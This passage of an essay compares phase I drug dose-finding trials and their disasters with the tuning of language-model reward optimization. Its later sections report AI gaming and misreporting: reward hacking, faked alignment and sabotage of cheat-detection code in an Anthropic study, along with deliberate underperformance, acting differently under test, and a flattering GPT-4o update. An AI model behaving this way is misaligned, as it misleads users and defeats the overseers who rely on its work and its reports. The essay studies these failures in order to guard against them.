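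Statisticians have instead concentrated on model-based designs. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 722 methodological papers published since 1990. More than 60% of the new designs in these papers were model-based, and fewer than 10% used simple rules like those of the 3+3 design.

Practice may now be changing quickly. OncoDaily's *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials* summarizes a review of 367 cancer trials from 2021 to 2024, in which the share with Bayesian designs rose from 48% to 75%. This is far above Li and colleagues' figure, but the newer review covered the protocols of industry-sponsored trials, while Li and colleagues covered published results, which appear years after investigators choose a design. The newer review probably also counts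 BOIN as Bayesian.

Li and colleagues attribute the slow uptake to a lack of time, statisticians, funding and published examples to follow. A team that trains language models may have plenty of statistical skill, but it has even fewer examples. Such a team is therefore most likely to use a design correctly if it fits in a printed table, as BOIN does. The 3+3 design's main advantage in medicine is that doctors already know it, which matters little to a team that has never run a phase I trial.

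### Harm that appears late

In 1993, fifteen people with hepatitis B took the antiviral drug fialuridine in a trial at the US National Institutes of Health. Earlier trials of the drug had lasted no more than four weeks, and this one was due to last 24. In the thirteenth week, one patient's liver suddenly failed. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but seven patients already had severe liver damage, which kept getting worse. Five of them died, and two survived after liver transplants.

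A 2016 trial in Rennes, France, tested BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme in the nervous system. Volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams without serious harm. Six others then began taking 50 milligrams every day. One became ill on the fifth day and died a week later. The other five took their next dose the morning after he entered the hospital, and four of them developed neurological symptoms.

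Cancer trials traditionally count only toxicities that appear in the first cycle of treatment, which often lasts three or four weeks. *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* explains that patients take many newer drugs for much longer than chemotherapy, so harm can appear after the count has ended. One suggested remedy is to observe patients beyond the first cycle. The trial then takes longer, because each cohort has to wait for the one before it.

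The *time-to-event continual reassessment method*, which Cheung and Chappell proposed in 2000, shortens the wait by giving partial weight to incomplete observations. If a patient has had no toxicity after a fraction w of the observation period, that patient contributes a factor of 1 − w·p to the likelihood instead of 1 − p, where p is the toxicity rate at the patient's dose. A patient who has had a toxicity counts in full.

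The same weighting works with EWOC. Suppose a developer runs a live trial in which failures can take eight weeks to appear. In the earlier example with six hypotheses, three clean responses at level 2 lowered the probability that level 3 was too high from 33% to 14%. If only two weeks have passed, each response gets a weight of one quarter and the probability falls only to 28%. This is above the 25% bound, so the search stays at level 2. After four weeks the probability is 23%, and the search can move up.

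A recent trial, *Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab*, used TITE-BOIN, the version of BOIN for late toxicity, to find a dose for patients with kidney cancer. It had about 27 patients and a nine-week observation period. In the simulations in *BE-BOIN*, four designs, most of them built for late toxicity, found the maximum tolerated dose in 52% to 56% of trials on average, with roughly 70 to 80 patients per trial. These designs saved time but were no more accurate than ordinary designs usually are.

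These methods also can't detect harm that appears after the observation period. In the early fialuridine trials, a patient who was well at four weeks would have counted as a full harm-free observation with a four-week period, but as only a sixth of one with a 24-week period. Choosing the period requires some idea of how late harm might appear. The simple weighting also assumes that harm is equally likely at any time during the period, so if most harm comes near the end, it gives too much weight to patients being well early on.

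Offline scoring avoids the wait because a labeler can judge a response as soon as the model writes it. But some harm builds up over many steps, and a label on one response can miss it, just as a test of a single dose can. In Laidlaw and colleagues' diabetes simulator, for example, a labeler who saw any one insulin dose would have found nothing wrong. For an agent, or a chatbot used for long conversations, the developer should label whole tasks or conversations. Each label then costs more, so the developer can afford fewer.

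### A bad starting dose and no gap between subjects

TGN1412 was an antibody designed to activate certain immune cells. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became the first people to receive it, about ten minutes apart. Within about an hour and a half, they began to have a violent immune reaction. All six suffered organ failure and needed intensive care, though all survived. The staff had given all six the drug before the first volunteer reacted, so they had no chance to spare the others.

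The starting dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, which had seemed very cautious. Later research found that some of the human immune cells that responded to the drug carry a receptor that the equivalent monkey cells lack. After the trial, a British expert group recommended giving a risky new drug to one person first, and considering the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect when choosing the starting dose.

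A bad starting dose can make an otherwise safe design unsafe. In Rogatko and colleagues' simulations of accelerated titration, 23% of patients had dose-limiting toxicities on average, but nearly half did when the starting dose was already the highest tolerable one. In that case, the first simulated patient never had a toxicity, so the design always moved on to a dose that was too high.

A reward-optimization search doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because it can start at the reference policy. Starting too low mostly wastes labels. When Ananthakrishnan and colleagues added three lower doses to the steep curve and started there, the 3+3 design still chose the right dose 68% of the time, but the median number of patients rose from 12 to 21. Accuracy didn't suffer because the added doses were almost never toxic.

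The problem of the misleading monkey tests does carry over, because a developer might find a limit with one reward model and assume it holds for the next. Wang and colleagues' two proxies agreed with the gold standard equally often, but policies trained against them failed in opposite ways. A large safety margin gives little protection if the earlier test could not have produced the failure.

Releasing a model to all users at once is like dosing all six volunteers within an hour. But a slower rollout of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would have protected users only if someone had been checking for flattery, because the small user trial before launch had gone well.

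### The wrong target

Sometimes a dose-finding trial works as planned but targets the wrong dose. Burnett and colleagues describe a 19-patient EWOC trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib that selected 750 milligrams a day, the highest dose tested. The estimated probability that more than a third of patients would have a dose-limiting toxicity was 7.3%, well below the 25% limit. But stomach and bowel problems were common at that dose. In 2017 the FDA lowered the recommended dose to 450 milligrams with food, which produces similar blood levels with fewer of these side effects.

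Sotorasib, another lung cancer drug, caused no dose-limiting toxicities in its first trial, so the investigators raised the dose to 960 milligrams a day. Blood levels were about the same from 180 milligrams upward, so much of the extra drug may have had no effect. The FDA approved the 960-milligram dose in 2021 but required the manufacturer to compare it with 240 milligrams. Tumors shrank in about 33% of patients on the high dose and 25% on the low one. With about 100 patients in each group, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The recommended dose is still 960 milligrams.

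In 2021 the FDA started Project Optimus to change how companies choose cancer doses. According to Riviere and colleagues, its main principles are that investigators should consider benefit as well as harm, including mild side effects that persist and severe ones that come late, and should compare two or more doses where appropriate, preferably in a randomized trial. Precision Oncology News' *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era* reports that the FDA's draft guidance gave similar advice about randomized comparisons.

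Companies seem to have responded. *FDA's Project Optimus Drives Increased Dose Optimization in Early Trials* (Targeted Oncology, 2025) reports that, in the review of 367 trials, fewer than 20% of protocols had a plan for optimizing the dose in 2021, while the vast majority did in 2024. OncoDaily puts the share for the whole sample at 30%, so most of the change must have come late.

The new target has also changed which trial designs count as good. *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can choose a suitable design for a cancer trial. Most past trials were designed to find the maximum tolerated dose, so their designs could not serve as the correct answers. Tang, Yang and colleagues instead used a decision tree in line with Project Optimus to derive a recommended design for each of 617 trials, and experts then reviewed the recommendations.

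With only basic facts about a trial, the five models tested chose the right class of design 44% of the time on average. Adding details from the trial's protocol raised this to 61%, and adding facts the researchers had inferred from the documents, such as how quickly patients would enroll, raised it to 81%. When the models also worked through a decision tree, they reached 87%. These figures measure agreement with one group's rules, and the researchers acknowledge that several designs can be reasonable for the same trial.

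When the models used the tree, the question about late toxicity caused more wrong answers than all the other questions combined. Answering it requires comparing how long toxicities take to appear with how fast patients enroll, and protocols seldom state this directly. A developer who asks a language model to choose a dose-finding design should answer that question themselves.

The mistake of aiming for the highest tolerable level carries over to reward optimization almost unchanged. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, gold reward levelled off well before the end of training, so a search for that level could have continued long after the benefit ended, as the sotorasib trial may have done. On the example ladder, level 4 is the highest tolerable level, but level 3 has the higher utility. The sotorasib comparison also shows how hard it can be to choose between two levels. With 100 gold labels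 at each, a developer would often get a similarly unclear result, and the lower level would then be the safer choice.

Faults such as padding and needless caution are the counterpart of mild but persistent side effects. They are minor in any one answer but tiresome when they appear in most, and a harm event that covers only unacceptable responses leaves them out. A developer can count them separately, with a higher target rate. MT-BOIN would suit this because it tracks two kinds of harm.

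### Harm that the trial does not count

In the early fialuridine trials, investigators attributed some signs of the drug's toxicity to the patients' illness. Optimizing a reward can also cause harm that is mistaken for something else or that appears in model behavior nobody is checking.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage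 the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Developers who labeled only chat responses in a dose-finding trial would therefore have found little wrong. The researchers had deliberately taught the model how to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary training. The result still gives developers good reason to use some gold labels on tasks unlike those used in training. If 12% of responses to such a task are sabotage, a random sample of 20 has a 92% chance of including at least one.

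Because the other misbehavior appeared as cheating became common, a developer could also treat any successful cheat as an early warning and count it as a harm event, even if its direct effects were trivial. But in the same study, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehavior, even though the model still cheated. The rate of cheating is therefore a useful warning only while the training instructions stay the same.

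A model may also perform below its ability without saying so, as models did in the evaluation experiments that Maier and colleagues cite. It could do the same in ordinary use, for example if it objected to a task's purpose.

Work that falls short of the model's ability is hard to count as a harm event, because a labeler who sees one poor result can't tell whether the model could have done better. The developer would have to compare matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, which takes many more labels than looking for an obviously bad response. If the success rate were 60% on one version and 50% on the other, the developer would need about 200 labels on each for the difference to equal two standard errors. Those 400 labels would exceed the entire budget considered here and cover only one optimization level.

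A model might behave differently because someone is testing it. Drug trials have no real equivalent of this problem, although they can also miss harm. If this happens, more labels from the same test won't reveal the harm, and none of the dose-finding designs correct for it.

### What a checkpoint can undo

The worst failures in medicine were permanent. The fialuridine patients' livers continued to fail after they stopped taking the drug, whereas a developer who returns to an earlier checkpoint gets back the same model. If a developer had run the prostate cancer trial's search offline, it would have been fairly useful. The eleven toxicities would have been labels on bad responses, and the developer could then have tested level 2, which the trial never did.

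A developer can also reduce the effect of chance order in ways a doctor can't. They can label responses to the same prompts at several levels of optimization, in random order, and return to any level later. If a search seems to have settled too early, they can run it again from a different starting level. These steps use up labels but harm nobody.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint doesn't undo what a deployed model has done. The model may have given bad advice or, if it is an agent, deleted files or sent messages. When OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, some users may already have acted on answers from the flattering version.

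The developer also has to go back to a checkpoint from before the model learned to cheat. In the Anthropic experiment, the wider misbehavior began at that point, which could be well before anyone noticed a problem. Going back to the last version that passed its tests would not be enough if those tests covered only chat. Before training again, the developer would have to fix the environments that rewarded cheating.
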